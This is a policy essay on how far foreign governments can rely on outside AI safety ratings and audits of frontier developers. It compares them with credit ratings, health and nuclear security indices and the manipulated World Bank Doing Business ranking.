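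Ten days later, the US government issued an order instead of relying on voluntary cooperation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter received on 12 June told the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to ensure compliance.

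The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also noted that the American and British governments had both helped test the safeguards before launch. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

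The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then OpenAI faced restrictions too. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said the government had requested. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) put the number at around 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer.

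OpenAI had concluded under its own safety framework that the strongest version, Sol, did not reach the "critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government asked for the limited release anyway, so it evidently didn't treat the company's threshold as decisive.

Anthropic and OpenAI led the AI Safety Index, but that didn't spare them either. Officials were reacting to what the models could do and whether someone could misuse them, while the index mostly grades how a company manages risk. A company can manage risk better and earn a higher grade even as its models become more dangerous.

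These decisions were much harder for outsiders to check than a rating. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes a researcher who called the process a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules. Critics feared that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, the government could favour some companies over others.

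The White House finished its voluntary scheme for testing AI models in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them. A foreign official can see that the US government allowed a model's release, but not which tests the model passed or whether US officials had doubts.

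### Who still needs a public grade?

A government with its own testers can choose which dangers to test for, test a model within days of its release and see the actual results. It has little reason to wait for a letter grade that combines hacking test results with assessments of privacy and lobbying. It might still use a rating to learn what model tests don't show, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or who can stop a release.

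Even skilled testers need access, though. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before an American review. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) includes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

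The White House dropped the request within weeks, according to an October Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even so, British access had depended on a decision in Washington. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear whether the unpublished American scheme prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

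Another government with enough money and expertise could test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 as CAISI did. But to measure the full abilities of the leading American models, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. A foreign government can therefore examine DeepSeek more freely than Anthropic, although Anthropic has the higher safety rating (C+, compared with DeepSeek's F).

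China is particularly poorly placed to evaluate American models. It has capable researchers, but they have little prospect of seeing an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic. American officials can download DeepSeek's weights, so a rating of DeepSeek is less useful to them than a rating of OpenAI is to Chinese officials.

Many smaller countries have neither large testing teams nor influence over frontier developers. They can read the published American and British results, but these are incomplete. CAISI has a mandate to publish evaluations of Chinese models, while the process Trump ordered for measuring the hacking abilities of covered models is classified. For governments without access to those results, the AI Safety Index is one of the few public sources that compare American and Chinese developers on the same questions.

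## How have outside ratings served governments in other fields?

Governments have used outside ratings of bonds, public health, nuclear security and business regulation for years, and some of these ratings had far more influence than AI safety ratings have now. The ratings in these fields differ from AI ratings and from each other in what they grade and in whether anyone can later check the grade against what happened.

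| | What it grades | Can outsiders see whether the grade was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings | Debts of companies and states | Yes, when the borrower repays or defaults |
| Global Health Security Index | States | Only in an epidemic, and countries count deaths differently |
| Nuclear Security Index | States | Rarely, because thefts are uncommon and security is secret |
| Doing Business ranking | States | Largely, by asking firms how long a permit took |
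| AI safety ratings | Companies | Partly, from accidents and model tests, but not for the worst risks |

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a private agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA the highest. Debts rated above a certain line are called "investment grade", and the rest "junk". *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate report, states that by some accounts Moody's, S&P and Fitch issue about 98% of all ratings.

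American regulators used credit ratings to keep financial firms away from risky assets. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognized agencies rated highly. Federal law also restricted savings associations from holding corporate bonds that were "not of investment grade". Officials no longer had to judge each bond, but what a savings association could legally own now depended partly on a private company's opinion.

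The agencies had a reason to give high ratings. Investors had once paid for ratings by subscription, but by the 2000s the banks that created the securities were paying for them, and a bank that expected a low rating could hire another agency. The Senate investigators concluded that accurate ratings of risky mortgage securities were against the short-term interests of Moody's and S&P. They also found that analysts at both agencies knew the mortgage market was becoming riskier.

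Legal requirements tied to ratings made this worse. Buyers can usually discount an opinion that the seller has paid for, but some banks, insurers and pension funds had to hold highly rated assets, so they needed the grade whether or not they believed it. The Senate report lists this legal demand among the causes of inflated ratings.

Most of the riskier American home loans ended up in mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from borrowers' monthly payments. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report, notes that most of these securities were rated investment grade. Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 of them in 2006 and 2007. They downgraded a substantial number within a year, and by 2010 they had cut many AAA ratings to junk.

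Rusch's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* quotes the commission's majority as calling the credit rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". Four members of the commission dissented.

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939 deleted "not of investment grade" from the law on savings associations and told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to set its own standard of creditworthiness. Section 939A required every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and replace the ratings with another standard, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. This work was still going on in June 2023, when SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) welcomed the removal of ratings from two rules. The act let rating agencies continue to charge the issuers they rated.

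AI safety ratings don't have the same conflict over payment, because the Future of Life Institute chooses which companies to grade and grades them whether or not they cooperate. Relying on the ratings in law would be a bigger danger. If a government barred developers with an F from public contracts, xAI might avoid the ban by answering the institute's survey. xAI scored 0.65 in July 2026, and a D- starts at 0.7. Full credit for answering the survey could add about 0.07 points if reviewers weighted the indicators in the survey's domain equally.

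A mistake in a developer's safety rating would also take longer to notice. When borrowers stopped paying their mortgages, investors could see within a few years that the credit ratings had been wrong. A developer with an undeserved C+ could go much longer without an accident that exposed the error, and if the accident were serious enough, learning from it would not make up for the harm.

### The Global Health Security Index

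Two American organizations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. They graded 195 countries on how prepared they were for disease outbreaks. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Prepared* describes 140 questions in 34 indicators and six categories. The researchers deliberately used only public information, as the AI raters mostly do.

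The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100. It went on to report more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

The GHS Index's *United States*, the country's score sheet, already showed part of the problem. It gave the United States 100 for emergency planning, against a world average of 16.9, but 0 for exercising its plans, against an average of 16.2. An official who saw only the overall score would have missed this gap. A developer's safety framework is also only a plan, so the same distinction between having a plan and exercising it applies.

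Early studies of the index were discouraging. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) based its conclusion on the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider and colleagues, 2020) compared the index with a second measure of preparedness, in which visiting experts assess a country together with its own officials. The two measures correlated at 0.82 with each other, but at only 0.31 and 0.37 with deaths per million people. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in deaths, and countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, not fewer.

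Two ratings can therefore agree closely and both predict outcomes poorly. The rankings of five AI companies by SaferAI and the AI Safety Index now have a correlation of 0.9, which is about as informative to a government as the correlation of 0.82 was in 2019.

The health index performed better as the pandemic went on. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and death rates was 0.52, again in the wrong direction. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have lower death rates. The correlation with the share of known cases that ended in death was stronger, at −0.74. The sample did not include the United States, so these results don't vindicate its score, the index's most embarrassing.

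Differences in counting may explain some of the early results. A country with good laboratories finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it can look worse than a country that misses them. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined excess deaths that were missing from official COVID-19 figures. The index's score for detecting disease was the most consistent predictor of these deaths.

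*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* tried to correct for the undercounting. With income held constant, a 10% higher score was associated with about 3% more reported deaths 300 days after a country's first case, though the plausible range included no effect. After adjusting for missing data and for the age of each population, since COVID-19 killed far more old people than young ones, the researchers found that a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths. The plausible range ran from 19.5% fewer deaths to no difference, so the corrected result supports the index only modestly.

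*Risky Business*, an NTI article on the American score, defends the index by arguing that the pandemic proved its main finding right, which was that national health security was weak everywhere and no country was fully prepared. That is a fair defence of the low scores in general, but not of the order of the countries, because almost any bad outcome would have fit that finding, whichever country suffered most. The AI Safety Index is in a similar position after the break-ins of 2026.

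Researchers studying the health index could at least compare how countries fared in the same pandemic. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, and most of them counted deaths in some way. AI developers have faced no comparable common test, because their accidents happen one at a time.

Ratings of capacity may predict performance better or worse for companies than for countries. A government may fail to use its laboratories and plans because its ministers, states and hospitals disagree. A chief executive can order the whole company to use a safeguard, so a developer's performance may match its capacity more closely. But the chief executive can also order staff to skip the safeguard when a competitor is about to release its next model.

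### The Nuclear Security Index

NTI also rates countries on their nuclear security, which they keep secret. Its Nuclear Security Index, first published in 2012, assesses how well they protect highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which thieves could use to build a bomb. NTI's *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023) also covers how well they protect nuclear facilities against sabotage.

Because states don't publish the number of guards at a plutonium store or the layout of its alarms, researchers at Economist Impact, NTI's partner on the Nuclear Security Index, rely on laws, official reports, academic work, news coverage and interviews with experts. They can establish, for example, whether a country has joined a treaty on protecting nuclear material and whether it has an independent regulator. When NTI introduced the index, it warned that the index was not a site-by-site review of "guns,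 guards, and gates". The index can therefore miss a badly guarded building in a country with excellent laws.

NTI ranks the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material separately from 154 others because the two groups need different protections. The others can still matter because a thief might hide material in them or move it through them.

The most useful part of the method is that, before publication, NTI shows preliminary results to the governments of countries and areas that have weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, and asks them to comment. For its fourth edition, NTI briefed government representatives in Washington and gave them six to eight weeks to reply. In 2023, 26 of 49 governments (53%) took part, according to NTI. A similar share of AI companies, five of nine (56%), answered the Future of Life Institute's latest survey, but the governments could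 see and dispute the data behind their scores.

This check is more likely to catch scores that are too low than scores that are too high, because a government has good reason to correct a low score but can stay silent about an inflated one. A government can also help NTI correct the date of a law without revealing anything about its guards.

Most of the evidence that the index changed anything comes from NTI, which publishes it. NTI says the index helped shape the agenda of the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of meetings of world leaders that ended in 2016, and still spurs countries to improve. It points out that Finland praised its own scores in a progress report to the last summit and that Australia renewed its commitments. But both countries had scored well, so neither example shows a country fixing a poor score. The summits had also begun in 2010, before the index existed, so leaders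 were already paying attention to nuclear theft. Prabhu (2014), an outside commentator, praised the attempt in *How To Read the NTI's Nuclear Materials Security Index* but noted that the data were scarce and unreliable.

This precedent is the closest of the four to a government's worry that someone will steal a model's weights. Thefts of either kind are rare, and the victim may want to hide them, so a long period without a known theft doesn't prove that security is good.

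NTI has an advantage over the AI raters because it rates states. Countries generally publish their laws and treaties, so researchers can score a country even when its government won't talk to them. A developer's internal security rules are private unless it chooses to publish them or a law such as California's requires it to describe them. Without similar public information, NTI's method would leave most AI developers without a score.

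### When rankings move governments

The evidence of influence is much better for the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, which compared countries on how cheap, quick and simple their rules were for companies. The Bank began publishing data in the early 2000s and a full ranking in 2006.

Kelley and Simmons (2019) argue in *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* that scores and rankings of states have power because they frame an issue in a particular way, extend the publisher's authority and, above all, prompt repeated comparisons. Governments then worry about their own reputation and their country's.

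Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested this on the World Bank's ranking. *The Power of Ranking* describes three ways the ranking put pressure on a government. Voters and local businesses could see that a neighbouring country did better. Investors might go elsewhere. The Bank also ranked countries on specific tasks, such as starting a business, so a poor rank could embarrass the officials responsible for a particular rule.

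Leaders cared about the ranking. Doshi and colleagues looked at 51 news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries on it. Officials in half of those countries had publicly committed to a target. Indonesia's president, for example, wanted the country to move from 109th to 40th.

More than 50 states had committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees carried out 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average. The rest carried out 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. Countries that set up a committee may simply have been keener on reform, although the two groups had similar growth, income and initial ranks. The committees also seem to have learned which reforms raised a country's rank most, since each reform moved their countries up by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 elsewhere.

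Publishing the ranking had a smaller effect than the speeches suggest. The researchers tested whether four measures of how hard it was to start a business fell faster after 2006. After allowing for the existing downward trend, they found a clear break in only two, the number of procedures and the cost, and the effects were modest, at roughly 2% and 5%. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes any sudden effect of the ranking hard to detect.

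An experiment gave clearer evidence about investors. Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed country, on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone saw the same economic figures, which were based on India's. Some also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, others read that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank.

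Investors who saw the rank of 130 gave answers about one point lower than those who saw no rank, while the rank of 30 made no significant difference. If AI buyers react the same way, DeepSeek's F could hurt it more than Anthropic's C+ helps Anthropic.

The AI Safety Index has some of the features that made Doing Business influential. It uses simple grades and repeats the comparison twice a year. But it lacks the World Bank's authority, and because it grades companies, it puts only indirect pressure on governments. Chinese leaders can treat DeepSeek's F as the company's problem. They might take more interest if foreign customers began avoiding Chinese models in general, or if the institute's claim that the grades mostly reflect Chinese regulation became widely known.

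A government's reforms can also raise its rank without changing much in practice. Doshi and colleagues cite a study that compared the ranking, which was based on formal rules, with surveys of firms' experiences. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries ranked higher. On many topics, the formal rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. SaferAI's scores have the same weakness, but the World Bank's critics could at least check its ranking by asking firms how long they had waited for permits.

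### How China kept its place

Governments that care about a ranking have a reason to press the people who produce it. In 2017 China ranked 78th in the World Bank's Doing Business report, and Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that its rank did not reflect the country's reforms. The Bank was then trying to raise more capital from its member states, including China.

The account of what happened next comes from an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which the World Bank hired in January 2021. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

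In October 2017 the Doing Business team calculated that China would fall to 85th in the next edition. China had improved, but countries close to it had improved more. A manager approved the report for printing on 16 October. Over the next few days, senior staff and the team discussed several ways to raise China's rank:

- Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons.
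- Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai would have helped China, but other countries with two cities in the data would have gained as well.
- Changing a few individual data points would affect China alone.

The team's leaders chose the last option. They looked for points on which there was some "reasonable question" and where a change would do the least damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, covering the time and rules involved in starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. For credit, experts already disagreed about the effect of a Chinese law, so the team could defend giving China more points for it. The three changes raised China's score by less than one point but its rank by seven places. The Bank published the report on 31 October with China in 78th place, the same rank as the year before.

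Machen and colleagues found that aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the team, and that Georgieva played a key role. They found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes. They said they were not accusing Chinese officials of misconduct, because governments often took a legitimate interest in their ranks.

Georgieva, who had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, said in a statement that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board later expressed full confidence in her and said its review had not conclusively shown that she played an improper role (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*).

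Staff also changed Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition, to move it past Jordan on a list of the countries that had improved most. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the ranking covered, and most of the employees investigators interviewed raised this conflict of interest. After China's disappointing result in 2017, the Bank had also worked with Chinese officials on advisory projects to improve the country's performance. SaferAI's work for G42 carried a similar risk on a much smaller scale.

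Employees did not report the irregularities internally until June 2020, more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data. Many told the investigators that they feared losing their jobs or being passed over for promotion. The rules for changing data were also largely unwritten, so staff had no clear procedure to cite when a manager asked for something improper.

The Bank paused Doing Business and reviewed its data. In December 2020 it still planned to publish another edition with corrected figures (World Bank 2020). On 16 September 2021 it released the investigators' report and ended Doing Business, saying that trust in its research was vital (World Bank 2021).

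China was both a rated country and a shareholder that the Bank needed. Neither China nor the United States has that kind of leverage over the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI. But both raters depend on some cooperation from the companies they grade, and a government could make cooperation harder for its own developers. The institute's reviewers also live in countries whose companies they assess. There is no sign that anyone has pressured them, and the institute protects them by keeping their individual grades confidential. But that confidentiality would also make it hard for an outsider to notice if a reviewer had changed a grade for the wrong reasons.

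## What would a rating need before a foreign government could rely on it?

A foreign official deciding how much to trust a developer with a good grade needs to know how often developers without safety competence get good grades too. If most do, the grade carries little information, however carefully the rater worked it out.

### From a grade to a belief

An illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a government starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer is competent. Competent developers earn a good grade 80% of the time, and other developers earn one 60% of the time. Out of 100 developers, 50 of them competent, 40 competent ones and 30 others would have good grades. The chance that a developer with a good grade is competent is therefore:

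40 ÷ (40 + 30) = 57%

If only 10 of the other 50 developers (20%) earned a good grade, the chance would be 40 ÷ (40 + 10) = 80%.

| Illustrative rating | Competent developers that get a good grade | Others that get a good grade | Chance of competence after a good grade | Chance of competence after a bad grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to pass | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Never fails a competent developer | 100% | 60% | 63% | 0% |
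| Hard to pass without competence | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The middle row shows that if every competent developer gets a good grade, a bad grade is conclusive evidence of incompetence, but the rater gains little else. To make good grades more believable, the rater has to make them harder for incompetent developers to get.

A rival government's confidence would probably start below 50%. If it started at 20%, a good grade from the easy rating would raise it to 25%, and a good grade from the hard rating would raise it to 50%.

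Several weak ratings can add up to strong evidence, but only if the raters' errors are independent. A government would need five independent good grades, of the kind that are easy to get, to raise its confidence in a developer from 50% to just over 80%. The existing ratings share too much evidence to count as fully independent.

Nobody has measured these percentages for a real rating, because there is no agreed list of competent developers. An official therefore has to judge from the rater's methods how easily a careless company could get a good rating.

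### Why promises are cheap to copy

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four kinds of costly signal in AI policy. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models. The sender bears a sunk cost at the start, for example by building a testing facility, and an installment cost later, for example by submitting its systems to continued verification. A reducible cost also comes at the start, but the sender can offset it over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

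A safety framework only loosely constrains a developer. A careless company could copy most of Anthropic's framework in an afternoon and get similar marks from a rater that grades the text. It would face consequences only if it broke a promise and someone noticed. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking. The final framework, published the next month, no longer had them. Whatever xAI's reasons were, thresholds that a company can drop so easily don't reliably distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be better at helping companies improve than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

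Practice is harder to imitate. A developer that skips its safety tests has no test logs and no engineers who can explain the results. To satisfy an inspector, it would have to do the work or forge the records, and repeated visits would make forgery harder. Inspections also take up staff time at careful developers, but those developers have already done most of the work. Passing an inspection therefore takes more effort for a careless developer than for a careful one, and this difference could bring the 60% in the illustration down towards 20%.

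Governments can still misread a costly signal. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may lack the context to interpret what they see. An official in Beijing could take an American developer's decision to hire an auditor as obedience to the White House and learn nothing about how careful the developer is.

### Evidence from inside the company

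*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for checking what developers do in practice. Two of SaferAI's raters and Robert Trager, from the AI Safety Index panel, are among its many authors. It proposes that auditors interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, governance records and the use of computing power. The audits would cover the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses internally, two areas on which current ratings have very little evidence.

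Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. They recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, so they rely less on what the company tells them. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

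The missing top level matters more to a foreign government than to most customers. A bank that uses Claude can probably assume that Anthropic isn't deceiving its auditors with help from the US government. A Chinese official assessing Anthropic, or an American official assessing DeepSeek, might not make the same assumption about a developer and its own government. An AAL-2 audit would still help them detect carelessness, because a company that has neglected its security is unlikely to have prepared an elaborate cover story.

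In September 2026, American AI developers agreed with President Trump to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This is narrower than assessing whether a system is safe, since a model designed for a dangerous purpose could pass. The companies also agreed to work on keeping their AI from hacking into other systems.

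Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December. The companies have until the end of January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start work before there are standards to check. The promises are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

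### Were the promises kept?

Anthropic already has a limited version of this check. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises that a third party will review about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without judging whether the report was right.

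The policy's rules for outside review of the Risk Reports themselves are stricter. Reviewers receive the full report, except what Anthropic must legally withhold, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticize Anthropic as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They can't have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on work with Anthropic and similar companies for their income.

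These rules would suit a foreign government well, but Anthropic has to apply them only when a Risk Report covers an extremely capable model and is heavily redacted. Its own executives, its board or the trust that helps govern it decide whether a report is that heavily redacted, though at least 200 employees will see the unredacted version and could object. The trust can also request an outside review of any Risk Report, but that review may be private. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment.

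Anthropic has the same problem as a foreign government. It promises to meet stricter safety standards in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, but admits that it will often lack the information to tell. A rating that companies trusted could therefore bring promises like this into effect, as well as inform officials.

Even American competitors have trouble arranging such checks. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and the deal would have covered only models that any customer could use.

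State governments may be better placed than independent raters to check developers' promises. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how California's SB 53 gives public bodies the power to verify what developers claim about their safety practices. New York and Illinois have followed with similar legal frameworks. If California ever penalized a developer for breaking its own safety framework, a foreign government would probably learn more from that case than from several years of grades.

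### Raters that both sides would accept

An American audit that satisfies California might still not satisfy Beijing. The AI Safety Index partly addresses this by including Yi Zeng on its panel, but he is the only one of the seven reviewers based in China. Because individual grades are confidential, a Chinese official can't see whether Zeng agreed with DeepSeek's F. The Future of Life Institute could publish separate averages for Chinese and Western reviewers, but with only one Chinese reviewer, that would reveal his grades. With three or four reviewers from each side, it could publish both averages without revealing anyone's grades. If the two averages matched, it would be hard to blame the result on national bias.

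A suspicious government would also look at where raters work next. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Neither move suggests that the work was biased, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to wait through a cooling-off period before moving to or from the industry.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Chinese and Western researchers, explores how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, a promise to "manage cyber risks responsibly" is too vague, but an inspector could establish whether a developer ran a particular hacking test before releasing a model. The paper also proposes that the US and China develop verification tools through research that both trust. It cautions that the available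 methods vary in maturity, and because it is a proposal, it doesn't show that either government would accept the results.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong also argues that third parties should run safety tests that others can repeat, and that AI systems should keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography can then prove to an outsider that an event took place without revealing the model's weights or data. This would make test results harder to forge, but it wouldn't show that the test was good or that the developer had no other, untested model.

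### Criteria for different legal systems

Raters from both countries would still need to agree on what to grade. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that existing international standards mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. Authorities in China, Europe and the United States are developing their own approaches, which could diverge. The researchers include staff of SaferAI and of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. They distinguish problems that experts haven't solved from good practices that experts agree on but companies haven't adopted. A joint rating could start with the agreed practices.

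The criteria should also describe what a developer has to achieve and leave open how it does so. A rater could ask whether someone checks, before each release, if the model could help people make biological weapons, and has the power to stop the release. An American developer might point to its safety framework, and a Chinese developer to its government's security assessment. Accepting either kind of evidence wouldn't automatically raise Chinese developers' grades, because no binding Chinese rule requires that assessment to cover biological weapons.

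Anthropic's policy also calls on countries to harmonise their rules for AI developers, including the evidence they require, to avoid a race to the bottom. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors test models against those standards, including Chinese open models. Limiting the standards to three severe risks would leave out matters like privacy and lobbying, on which the US and Chinese governments have less reason to agree.

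### Money and dates

AI Lab Watch shows the risk of relying on one unpaid person for a rating. Developers could easily fund a better one, but then the rater would depend on the companies it grades, as credit rating agencies did. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and contracts to include standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

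One proposal is to have the auditors overseen by a nonprofit modelled on the body that supervises accounting firms in the United States. The US government would approve the nonprofit's standards, which might reassure America's allies more than China. If several governments paid into a shared fund for raters and committed the money years in advance, it would be harder for any one of them to punish a rater for a bad grade.

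The date of a grade matters too. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, conduct another review after a major release or incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically.

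None of the three main ratings works like this. By early December 2026, the evidence behind the AI Safety Index was six months old. Anthropic's Risk Reports, by contrast, describe its models as they were no more than 30 days before publication. In the illustration, if an official thought there was an even chance that a company had changed enough to make its old grade worthless, the 80% confidence from the hard rating would fall to 65%, halfway back to the initial 50%.

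More frequent audits would only partly solve the problem of outdated ratings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even a new rating could therefore rest on a test that no longer works.

### Secrets, spies and trade

Developers have a good reason to resist deep access, because an auditor who can examine their security might also leak its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements, or using AI to summarize it. The public would get a shortened report, and some regulators would get the full one. Foreign governments would probably get only the public version. Anthropic's policy also allows the company to withhold information because of export controls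 or national security rules, which could exclude a foreign reviewer even if Anthropic wanted to cooperate.

Rival governments may fear espionage as well. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a LessWrong post, describes a proposal called the Glass Perimeter, which assumes that adversaries could agree to physical inspections but would never trust the same computer chips. It uses optical splitters, which divide a light signal so that two receivers get the same data. Each side could then presumably check the data on its own chips. This might reduce the fear that a rival had tampered with the equipment, but it wouldn't help if a government refused to admit inspectors.

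Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects suspicions about intent, access and verification to make the new US–China talks on AI safety fragile. A rating run by either side would face the same suspicions, and a low grade could make them worse. Under the Tech Policy Press proposal, the United States could bar sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that hadn't passed American safety certification. DeepSeek could lose many of its users if it failed, and Beijing would have reason to suspect that this was the aim, especially after the US commerce secretary presented tests of DeepSeek as a contest with "adversary AI". A rater could reduce this suspicion by publishing its standards in advance, applying them equally to American models and hearing appeals, but it couldn't stop a government from using an honest grade as an excuse for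 protectionism.

High grades, by contrast, may lead officials to relax too much. Even under the hard rating in the illustration, one in five developers with good grades would be incompetent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than the public. Stelling and colleagues note that, under their own method, a company could score well for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor without the necessary expertise.

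Better auditors wouldn't entirely remove this danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still notoriously hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Are rough grades better than none?

Even a weak rating can help a government without its own testers decide which developers to question. If the easy rating from the illustration were applied to ten developers, five of them competent, three would get bad grades, and two of those three would be incompetent. A ministry with enough staff to question only three developers would find two incompetent ones by choosing those with bad grades, compared with 1.5 on average if it chose at random. The gain is small, but it requires almost nothing from the ministry. The ministry could also use the published evidence to write its questions,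 for example by asking Mistral about each "Not Mentioned" in the AI Safety Index's grading sheets.

Ratings are least useful to a government that can inspect developers directly. An inspector who has read a company's test logs and interviewed its engineers learns nothing from a grade based on the public summary of the same tests. Treating the grade as additional evidence would count those tests twice.

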